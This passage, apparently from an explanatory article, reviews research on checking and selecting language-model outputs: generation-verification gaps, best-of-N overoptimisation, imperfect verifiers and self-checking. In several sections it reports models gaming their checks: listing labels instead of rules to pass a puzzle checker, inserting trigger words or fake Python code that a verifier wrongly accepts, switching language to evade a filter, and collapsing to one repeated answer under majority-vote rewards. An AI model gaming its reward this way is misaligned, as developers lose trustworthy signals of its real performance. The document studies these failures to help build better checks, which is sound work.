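They used 288 puzzles on 4-by-4 grids, each with a single solution. To check a completed grid, a model has to confirm that each row, column and 2-by-2 block contains the digits 1 to 4, and that the original clues are still in place. Each model generated solutions and then judged them, reasoning step by step both times. They also tested trivia questions, with 3,610 examples from a dataset called Natural Questions. For the Qwen-2 models, the results were:

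| Parameters (billions) | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap (points) | Trivia accuracy (%) | Trivia gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.09 | 6.51 | −0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 13.87 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 2.09 | −0.07 | 29.09 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 8.82 | 16.99 | 41.45 | 0.28 |

On sudoku, only the largest model gained from selection. Its accuracy roughly tripled, from 8.8 per cent of all its solutions to 25.8 per cent of the selected ones. In other model families, too, only models with about 70 billion parameters gained much.

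The smaller models rarely produced a correct grid, and they must have failed at checking as well. A perfect verifier would have picked out the few correct grids, making their gap positive instead of zero. Most of the models had a positive gap on school mathematics problems, where checking seems to save much less work than it does in sudoku. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen plenty of mathematical checking during pre-training and very little sudoku checking. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

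These models are old, and a leading model today would probably have no trouble with a 4-by-4 grid. But the difficulty extended beyond sudoku. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) found that models struggled to check whether a course timetable respected limits on time and capacity, which a short program can do. They did poorly on travel plans even when they only had to rank two options.

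The trivia gap stayed below 1 percentage point at every size, and a second selection rule gave gaps within 0.05 points of zero. Song and colleagues had predicted this. A model that never learned who wrote a certain song can't work out the answer or check a proposed one, because both tasks require that fact.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Newer experiments show that this is only partly right, because models can recognise some facts that they can't recall (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026). *The Future of Facts* distinguishes this factual gap from the computational gap in problems like sudoku and from an aesthetic gap, as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it.

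The researchers controlled what the models had seen by inventing 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. At each stage, they tested whether the models could give the answer and, separately, whether the models could accept the correct answer and reject a wrong one.

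Every model learned to check the facts before it could produce them. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training, although in one small model it lasted throughout. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old answers fell sharply, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text, fell steadily as the gap opened and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

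Then Davidson and colleagues changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models switched to producing the new answers but, when asked to check, accepted both the new and the old ones. Their training data did not indicate that the old answers were now wrong. A developer who used such a model to filter outputs might therefore let outdated facts into the training set. The risk is greater when the candidates come from an older model or from documents, because the model's own samples would contain few outdated answers.

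They found a similar pattern when they tested leading models on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which receive different amounts of coverage online. The models could neither recall nor check facts with very little coverage, and could do both for facts with a lot. In between, the models could often check facts that they couldn't recall. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50 per cent of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80 per cent of correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of altered ones.

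If the model were equally good at rejecting its own wrong answers, selection would raise its accuracy on these games from 50 to 87 per cent. But Davidson and colleagues tested it only on altered scores that they supplied. It may be worse at rejecting its own mistakes, because it already gives those answers a high probability. This may also be why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia, since their models judged only their own answers. Another possible reason is that many trivia questions concern facts that a model has either learned thoroughly or never seen, and in both cases there would be little or no gap.

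More reasoning did not close the gap. It had little effect on how often the models recalled the right answer, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers.

### Models that wrote better than people and judged worse

In 2023 there was some evidence that models might be relatively better at producing than at checking. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarisation and common sense. In one version of each task, the model or person wrote an answer and crowd workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model or person chose the correct answer from a list.

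On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. The models also did much worse when the wrong options were harder to spot. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article 100 per cent of the time when the wrong options were easy to spot and 19 per cent of the time when they were hard to spot, while people remained accurate.

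West and colleagues compared models with people, so their results do not show that checking was harder than producing for GPT-4. A model can be worse than people at choosing answers and still choose more accurately than it writes. The two scores also measure different things, because a question can have many acceptable written answers but only one correct option on a list. With images, the models that chose between pictures were more accurate than the model that generated them, but still less accurate than people.

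The fall from 100 to 19 per cent matters more for the loop, because a verifier's accuracy depends on which wrong outputs it has to reject. A developer who measures its false-accept rate on obvious errors may greatly underestimate how often it accepts a good policy's errors.

### Showing one flaw and ruling out all of them

The median function from earlier shows how much the difficulty of a check depends on the exact question. Suppose a model writes the function in Java, where ordinary integers can't exceed 2,147,483,647. For a list of even length, the function adds the two middle numbers and halves the sum. It passes every test with small numbers, but if both middle numbers are 2,000,000,000, Java wraps their sum around to a negative number and the function returns −147,483,648.

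This flaw is easy to write without noticing, but once somebody supplies the two numbers, one run is enough to confirm it. To rule out all flaws by testing, the developer would have to try every possible list. There are $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, lists of two numbers alone, and testing them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

Whether some input makes a program fail is an NP question, at least for fast programs and inputs of limited length, because a failing input is short evidence for a "yes". Whether the program works on every input is a co-NP question, meaning that a "no" has short evidence. Most computer scientists believe that for some co-NP problems, a "yes" has no short evidence. Even so, a correct program isn't always hard to verify, because a proof can cover all inputs at once. An attempt to prove the Java function correct would fail at the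 addition, where the sum doesn't always fit.

A deliberate flaw can be much harder to find. If the function failed on only one of those pairs, a million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding it. Someone who reads the code may do better, but only if the flaw isn't disguised.

### Wentworth's argument and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that "verification is easier than generation" is not true in general. P ≠ NP can support the claim only for problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. This is trivial because the writer can choose a simple program. A general verifier has to handle any program it receives, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

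One reply is that a verifier doesn't have to decide every case. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so and ask for another. In the training loop, this means using a strict verifier, which rejects many good outputs to accept very few bad ones, and generating more candidates to replace those it rejects. But a program can look obviously correct and still be wrong, especially if whatever produced it was optimised to pass inspection.

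Others point out that whoever produces an output can supply evidence with it. It is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to confirm that the result has exactly two prime factors, unless the factors come with it. Similarly, a model can submit a proof along with its program, and the developer can reject the pair if the proof is too hard to follow. Lean works this way. The model then has to produce a proof as well as a program, and somebody has to state formally what the program should do.

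A further reply is that a second model can act as a critic, pointing out flaws for people to check. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that people are bad at finding every bug in a large body of code, but can judge much more easily whether a bug that a model points out is real. However, an output may still have flaws when the critic finds none. Wentworth's side also doubts that people can always judge a flaw they are shown, and cites the unreliability of juries. This is weak evidence, because although jurors hear each lawyer criticise the other's case, their verdicts may be unreliable for other reasons.

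Much of the disagreement is about everyday experience. People review papers with less effort than it takes to write them, and can tell that software is useful without being able to build it. Wentworth answers that reviewers are not expected to catch every error. *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano* (2024) extends this to ordinary purchases. A buyer may want the fridge that best serves their long-term values, but can't write down a test for that. A badly positioned chair and screen can cause neck pain hours later, and the user may not realise why. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI.

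Some commenters objected that choosing a fridge is not a computational problem, so it makes little sense to place it outside NP. Another reply was that Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is easy, not the claim that it is easier than producing. Even a buyer who misses some of a fridge's faults does better to choose one in a shop than to build one. Wentworth responded that for a dangerous AI system, one property that is both essential to safety and hard to check is enough to make delegation fail.

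Both positions can be right because they concern different standards. Training on selected programs can improve the average program even if the tests miss the Java flaw every time, and that may be enough for a developer who wants a better coding assistant. But if one missed flaw could cause a disaster, a better average is not much help, and the developer needs evidence that covers every input.

Repeated training can also change how hard the outputs are to check. If a developer keeps only programs whose correctness is easy to see, the model may learn to write simpler programs. It may also learn to write programs that look simple but contain errors the check misses.

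## What selection does to the errors of an imperfect check

In the earlier example, a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct outputs and 10 per cent of incorrect ones raised the share of correct outputs from 20 to 69 per cent. On problems that the model solves only one time in a hundred, the same verifier accepts mostly incorrect outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are correct and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 990 of the 9,900 incorrect ones, so 8 per cent of the accepted outputs are correct.

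The verifier's average accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases, so a developer can't use that figure to predict how good the training set will be. A verifier that rejected everything would score 99 per cent on the harder problems and select nothing. For nine in ten accepted outputs to be correct at this success rate, the verifier has to be about 900 times as likely to accept a correct output as an incorrect one. If it still accepts 90 per cent of correct outputs, its false-accept rate can be no higher than about 0.1 per cent.

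### Resampling until something passes

On a given problem, more attempts make it more likely that some program passes the tests, but they don't change the share of passing programs that are correct, and that share limits accuracy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on two sets of short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had each model write at least 50 programs per task, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them again on much larger test suites. Weaker models had a larger share of their passing programs fail the larger suites. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

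Stroebl and colleagues also gave each model a point for a correct program and deducted points for a wrong one that passed. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the calculation didn't penalise extra attempts. For a weak model it could be zero if the deduction for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one.

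False accepts do little harm when there are few attempts and the false-accept rate is low. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that with $N$ attempts and a false-accept rate of $f$, they reduce the success rate by at most $Nf$. With eight attempts and a rate of 0.1 per cent, the reduction is at most 0.8 percentage points.

### When a mistake gets the highest score

Best-of-N can do worse than resampling because it looks for the highest score, and the highest score may belong to a mistake. Suppose 20 per cent of a policy's outputs are good, 1 per cent are worthless but get the highest scores, and the other 79 per cent are bad and get the lowest scores. Best-of-N returns a good output if the batch contains at least one good output and no worthless ones, which has probability

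$$0.99^N - 0.79^N.$$

| N | Good (%) | Worthless but top-scoring (%) | Bad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 79 |
| 4 | 57 | 4 | 39 |
| 16 | 83 | 15 | 2 |
| 256 | 8 | 92 | 0 |

Accuracy peaks at N = 14. Beyond that, increasing the batch size mainly raises the chance of including a worthless output.

With its threshold set between the bad and the good outputs, this verifier classifies 99 per cent of outputs correctly. The other 1 per cent score just above the good outputs. If they had scored just below the good outputs instead, the verifier's average accuracy could have been the same, but best-of-256 would almost always have returned a good output.

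### Overoptimisation in experiments

Researchers call this rise and fall overoptimisation. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports an early case, in which a verifier with 6 billion parameters ranked a model's solutions. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then started to fall, probably because the larger batches contained wrong solutions that the verifier ranked highly. Taking a vote among the few highest-ranked solutions worked better than using only the top one.

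Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve of true score against strength of selection. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every point, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and recorded the larger model's score, which they treated as the true score.

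The true score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in true score, RL is reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Since the divergence is $d^2$, moving four times as far as the best point loses the entire gain. For reinforcement learning the corresponding factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000.

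Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, so more selection keeps helping. The true score can fall only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring outputs, as in the example with the worthless 1 per cent.

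Training directly on preferences doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO.

More recent work asks how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

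$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ the KL divergence in nats, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $q$ the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The divergence worth using therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If $q = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by 21 per cent.

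They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fit almost as well. They did not test it with human preferences.

### Selecting less greedily

Huang and colleagues, who proved that no selection method can overcome poor coverage and an inaccurate reward model, also worked out how best-of-N behaves as N grows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs and $C$ the coverage coefficient of a good comparison policy. If quality is on a scale from 0 to 1, then once N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy by at most an amount on the order of

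$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the batch is more likely to contain a good output, while the second grows because the batch includes rarer outputs, where the reward model may be badly wrong. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the second term is 0.1 at N = 4 and 0.8 at N = 256. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall does grow at about this rate in some cases. A developer can choose N to balance the two terms, but even the best N can leave a larger shortfall than another method would.

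Their alternative samples from the distribution

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ controls the caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, let the bad outputs score 0, the good ones 1 and the worthless ones 1.1. With $\beta = 0.211$, $\lambda$ is 0, and the method picks a good output 95 per cent of the time. More samples don't change this, because a worthless output gets only 10 per cent more weight than a good one. Best-of-N in effect gives it all the weight.

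Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it allows that a high score on a rare output may be an error. With the right $\beta$, its guarantee matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N eventually became less accurate as N grew, while the pessimistic method did not. However, a developer can choose $\beta$ badly, because the best value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which the developer rarely knows. At $\beta = 0.001$, the same formula picks only worthless outputs.

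The loop doesn't need a single best output, so a developer selecting training data can get much of the same benefit by keeping every output that scores above a threshold. In the example, this keeps 20 good outputs for every worthless one.

### False accepts cost more than false rejects

If the model can try again, rejecting a correct output only means it has to make another attempt, but accepting a wrong output puts an error in the result. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses this difference for verifiers that check a solution one step at a time.

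Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model proposes a correct next step 30 per cent of the time. Without checks, about one attempt in 170,000 is correct throughout. With a verifier that never accepts a wrong step but rejects half of the correct ones, the model needs about 67 proposed steps per solution. If the verifier also accepts 1 per cent of wrong steps, each accepted step has a 4.5 per cent chance of being wrong, and 37 per cent of finished solutions contain an error. Removing the false rejects would only halve the number of proposed steps.

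Balcan and colleagues prove that the rate of wrong solutions depends on the verifier's false accepts. But in some of their examples, allowing one more false accept while the verifier is learning prevents an arbitrarily large number of false rejects. They also show that the verifier should learn from the partial solutions that its own decisions lead to. If it learns only from recordings of an expert checking solutions, its training data may never include the wrong steps that follow from its own mistakes.

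*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a verifier by its ROC curve, which plots the share of correct outputs the verifier accepts against its false-accept rate as the threshold changes. The curve and the policy's coverage together determine how much quality a sampling method loses. For hard problems, the region of the curve where the false-accept rate is close to zero matters most, and an average over all outputs is a poor measure of it.

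The two kinds of error also affect reinforcement learning differently. Rad and colleagues compared two sets of runs, and in both, the rates at which the verifier accepted correct and incorrect programs differed by 0.3. Final accuracy was 16.0 per cent when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 per cent when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 per cent without errors.

### Combining verifiers

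A second verifier can make up for the weakness of the first. If both accept 90 per cent of correct outputs and 10 per cent of incorrect ones, and their errors are independent, each acceptance makes the odds that an output is correct nine times higher. When one output in a hundred is correct, requiring both to accept raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 8 to 45 per cent. A third such verifier raises it to 88 per cent.

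The verifiers can also do different jobs. *T1* (2025) uses a tool to filter out wrong solutions before a noisy verifier picks one, and proves for a simple model with two possible answers that better filtering always raises best-of-N accuracy. In Dughmi and colleagues' procedure, an exact check determines which outputs are finally accepted, so errors in the low-compute score waste computation but don't let wrong outputs through.

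These calculations are too optimistic if the verifiers make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A model that checks its own outputs may likewise repeat its mistakes when checking.

### What training adds

An error in search affects one output. Training can turn it into a habit, and the next round starts from there.

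In the example with the worthless 1 per cent, best-of-16 returns a good output 83 per cent of the time and a worthless one 15 per cent of the time. If the developer trains a policy that copies this distribution exactly, a single attempt from the new policy is worthless 15 per cent of the time, and a second round of best-of-16 raises this to 92 per cent. Accuracy rises from 20 to 83 per cent in the first round and falls to 8 per cent in the second, because two rounds of best-of-16 have the same effect as one round of best-of-256. The verifier's average score rises in both rounds, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady improvement.

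If best-of-256 gives bad results, the developer can go back to best-of-16, because search leaves the policy unchanged. Training on those results puts their errors into the parameters, and the errors may then also appear on prompts that nobody searched.

Training also changes which errors the verifier has to catch. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier without reference answers accepted 32 per cent of a weak model's wrong outputs and 83 per cent of a strong model's. A false-accept rate measured at the start of training may therefore be much lower than the rate at the end.

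### A model that learned to pass the check

*Checking the Checkers* summarises results from Helff and colleagues (2026), who studied models trained with reinforcement learning to solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives labelled examples, and the model must find a general rule that explains them. The checking program tested only whether an answer gave the right labels, so an answer that listed the labels one by one also passed.

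The models learned to make such lists, and one did so on up to 74 per cent of hard puzzles. In a training run with this check, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the true score stalled. The check was deterministic and made no mistakes about the labels, but the puzzles required something other than labels.

A stricter check kept the two scores almost equal. It also tested each answer on a copy of the puzzle with the same structure but different names, where a real rule still works but a list of the old labels doesn't.

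### Noisy checks that still helped

Errors in the check don't always cause this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs and added random errors to the rewards. Average accuracy late in training was within 1 percentage point of the accuracy without added errors at error rates of up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent. They did too few runs to rule out larger losses.

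Real tests make the same mistake every time, which could be more harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two test suites for the same 250 programming tasks, one with about three tests per task and the other with about 105. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing only the suite used to reward them.

The small suite gave rewards that were 8.37 percentage points too high, and about half of the wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs. Most of the others failed the larger suite more because of the suite than the program. On new tasks, however, the model trained with the small suite was only 0.20 points less accurate, and the experiment ruled out a difference of more than 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training.

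### Whether the policy can learn the mistake

These cases differ in whether the policy can learn to produce something that the verifier wrongly accepts. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, in which a kind of output becomes more common if it earns more than the average reward. Two verifiers might both accept 90 per cent of correct outputs and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. If the first makes its errors at random, any wrong output has a one in ten chance of passing, so correct outputs earn much more on average and come to dominate. The second always accepts wrong outputs that contain a certain phrase, which appears in a tenth of them. These outputs pass more often than correct ones, so training rewards the policy for learning the phrase.

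Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of verifier errors on models learning to add and subtract decimal numbers. They could check every answer exactly, so they deliberately added errors to the verifier and tracked the true accuracy. Random errors mostly delayed learning. False rejects usually did the same, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model responded by answering in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector.

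The verifier's false accepts did lasting damage when the models could learn to trigger them, but how much depended on the trigger. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", one model learned to start with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an exact verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

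Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how good the outputs with a trigger are to begin with. Let $S$ be the set of outputs that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ the advantage of output $y$, which is the weight GRPO would give it if every reward were correct. The conditional advantage is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} A^*(y).$$

If a trigger is common at the start of training and its conditional advantage is negative, training tends to collapse because the reward pushes the model towards worse answers. If the conditional advantage is positive, accuracy usually levels off too early. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tend to disappear because the correct verdicts penalise them before the model learns to use them.

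A verifier with a lower error rate doesn't always lead to more accurate models. In another test, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept close answers on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up less accurate. The models probably learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

In Zhang's experiment, the wrong programs had no such shared trigger. In the largest group of false accepts, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. A bug that happens to pass the tests on one task is little help on the next. This explanation was proposed after the results were known. The models were also small and trained for only 400 steps, and a more capable model might find a shortcut that works across many tasks.

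### Finding the errors before the policy does

A developer can look for weak tests before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the small test suite but failed the large one. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the false accepts.

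Another approach is to train the verifier on outputs that fool it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one model learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and the verifier then trained on them. After several rounds, finding a wrong solution that fooled the verifier took many more training steps. *Checking the Checkers* describes a newer experiment in which similar training cut a judge's false accepts during reinforcement learning from an average of 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a fresh search found new phrases that fooled the improved judges between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

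A more accurate verifier may help less than expected. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Average accuracy is therefore some guide to whether a judge will help, at least when the differences are large. But in another study, a much more accurate verifier for mathematics improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

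If an exact check exists but is impractical to run every time, a developer can run it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact verifier in one step out of ten was mostly enough to keep accuracy from levelling off early, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. When the most reliable judge available is a person, an occasional check helps only if the model hasn't also learned to mislead people.

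## Models that check their own outputs

Without tests, an answer key or an expert, a developer can still train a model on its own search results by having it check its own answers. This works even on questions that nobody has solved, and the checking may improve as the model does. But because the same model produces and checks the answers, checking adds no outside information. Any gain has to come from the extra computation, and the model may repeat its mistakes when it checks.

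### Four kinds of self-check

The simplest self-check is the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer, which Huang and colleagues used in their sharpening experiments. It takes almost no extra compute, because the model calculates it while writing. Each further word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower. When a version of GPT-3.5 answered school mathematics problems, this check favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning, and accuracy could fall as more answers were sampled. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the answer is one way to reduce this bias.

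A majority vote counts final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. Each answer's share of the vote estimates the total probability of all the outputs that end in that answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 25 samples is right about 85 per cent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 15 per cent. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, which rules out essays. In Huang and colleagues' tests, majority votes and length-adjusted probabilities generally improved accuracy more than plain probabilities did.

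For a prompted judgement, the developer puts the question and the answer into a new prompt and asks the model whether the answer is correct. Song and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the model replies with a single word, and the score is

$$\frac{\pi(\text{Correct})}{\pi(\text{Correct}) + \pi(\text{Incorrect})}.$$

A model can also check its own output by reasoning first and then giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. Every model tested gave 10 more often than any other score, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the output is good.

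The model can also compare answers in pairs. A knockout tournament of 32 answers takes 31 comparisons over five rounds. In Song and colleagues' experiments, each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before, because a wrong answer that looks right to the model keeps winning.

### Why shared mistakes matter more than their number

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. Another 20 contain slips, such as a miscopied number. The last 20 rest on a false assumption, for example that a price returns to its old level after rising by 20 per cent and then falling by 20 per cent. When the model checks its work, it rejects every answer with a slip but accepts the other 80, of which 75 per cent are correct. A second check changes nothing, because the model still makes the same false assumption.

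Suppose a verifier also accepts half of the wrong answers, but at random. One check again gives 75 per cent, but a second gives 86 per cent and a third 92 per cent. A verifier that accepts 70 per cent of wrong answers at random makes more mistakes than the self-check on any single pass, but it still reaches 86 per cent after four checks because later checks can catch wrong answers that earlier ones accepted.

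After training, a policy that copies the self-checked answers exactly no longer makes slips, but it applies the false belief in 25 per cent of its answers, up from 20. In the next round it accepts all its answers, so the generation-verification gap is zero even though a quarter of them are wrong.

Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. Song and colleagues had models judge each answer 64 times, and for most answers the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time. Repeating a check therefore corrects few of such a model's errors, but asking in a different way may correct more. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the correlations between the one-word check, the reasoned verdict and the reasoned score were only 0.18 to 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed several checks improved selection in nearly every case. However, noise in each check can also lower the correlations,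 and an error that comes from a false belief may pass every check.

### Model size and cross-checking

Song and colleagues measured the gap on 1,320 school mathematics problems, drawing 128 answers to each. These are the results for the Qwen-2 models, with the relative gap as a share of the largest possible improvement:

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gap, one-word check (points) | Relative gap, one-word check (%) | Gap, reasoned score (points) | Relative gap, reasoned score (%) |
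|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 48.8 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 76.4 | 4.7 | 19.7 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| 72 | 81.7 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 2.1 | 14.3 |

Under the reasoned score, the relative gap grows with model size. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap shows no such trend, because larger models have fewer errors left to remove. With the one-word check, however, the relative gap is smaller for the largest model than for the second largest. The upward trend was also absent in two of the three families of instruction-tuned models they tested.

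They conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but the smallest Qwen-2 model is a partial exception. Keeping the answers with the highest one-word scores for each problem raised accuracy by 3.4 points, while keeping every answer with a score of at least 0.8 lowered it by 6.6 points. A developer without an answer key could not tell which rule to use.

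To separate the ability to check from the ability to answer, Song and colleagues also had the models check each other. The next table gives the gap in percentage points with the one-word check:

| Generator | Checked by 0.5B | Checked by 1.5B | Checked by 7B | Checked by 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
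| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Strong verifiers help weak generators most. When the largest model checks the smallest one's outputs, accuracy nearly doubles, from 26 to 51 per cent. Accuracy falls by 4 points when the smallest model checks the largest one's outputs, because it cannot detect the larger model's few errors and rejects correct answers.

The row for the 7B generator may also show a small effect of shared mistakes. Both smaller models checked the 7B model's answers slightly better than it did, although they are much worse at solving the problems. This advantage disappears with the reasoned score, where only the 72B model checked those answers better than the 7B model did. The models also belong to one family and probably learned from similar data, so they may share more mistakes than unrelated models would.

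### Training on the most probable answers

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most probable of 50 answers to each question. They then compared one random sample from each trained model with the answer the original model gives when it picks the most likely word at each step.

Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 19 per cent in relative terms, so a model that had solved half of the problems would now solve about 60 per cent. Phi-3.5-Mini also gained 12 per cent on true-or-false logic questions but only 2 per cent on school mathematics, where the probability of an answer was a poorer guide to whether it was correct. Mistral-7B gained 9 per cent (plus or minus 6) on competition mathematics, after spending about 90 per cent of its training recovering from an initial drop.

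These figures are probably higher than a developer should expect, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task on which selection had already worked well, and they report the best checkpoint from each training run. But for most questions at least one of the 50 samples was correct, so a better self-check could have selected correct answers more often.

### Training on the majority answer

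Reinforcement learning can optimise a model against its own check much more than one round of fine-tuning does. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Each answer that agreed with the majority received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. The majority answers that determined these rewards changed as the model changed.

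The model's average accuracy peaked at about double that of the original model on three sets of competition problems not used in training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set called DAPO, its accuracy peaked at about 75 per cent of that level after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed while its reward suddenly rose.

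The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward, because identical answers always agree. Agreement had been a good sign of correctness only while the model's answers came from attempts to solve each problem.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training early, using correct answers to 1 per cent of the problems to find the peak. Another was to take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the answers during training. A third way was to train only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities, which can be selected without an answer key. This training stayed stable for three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as training on all of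 DAPO with correct answers.

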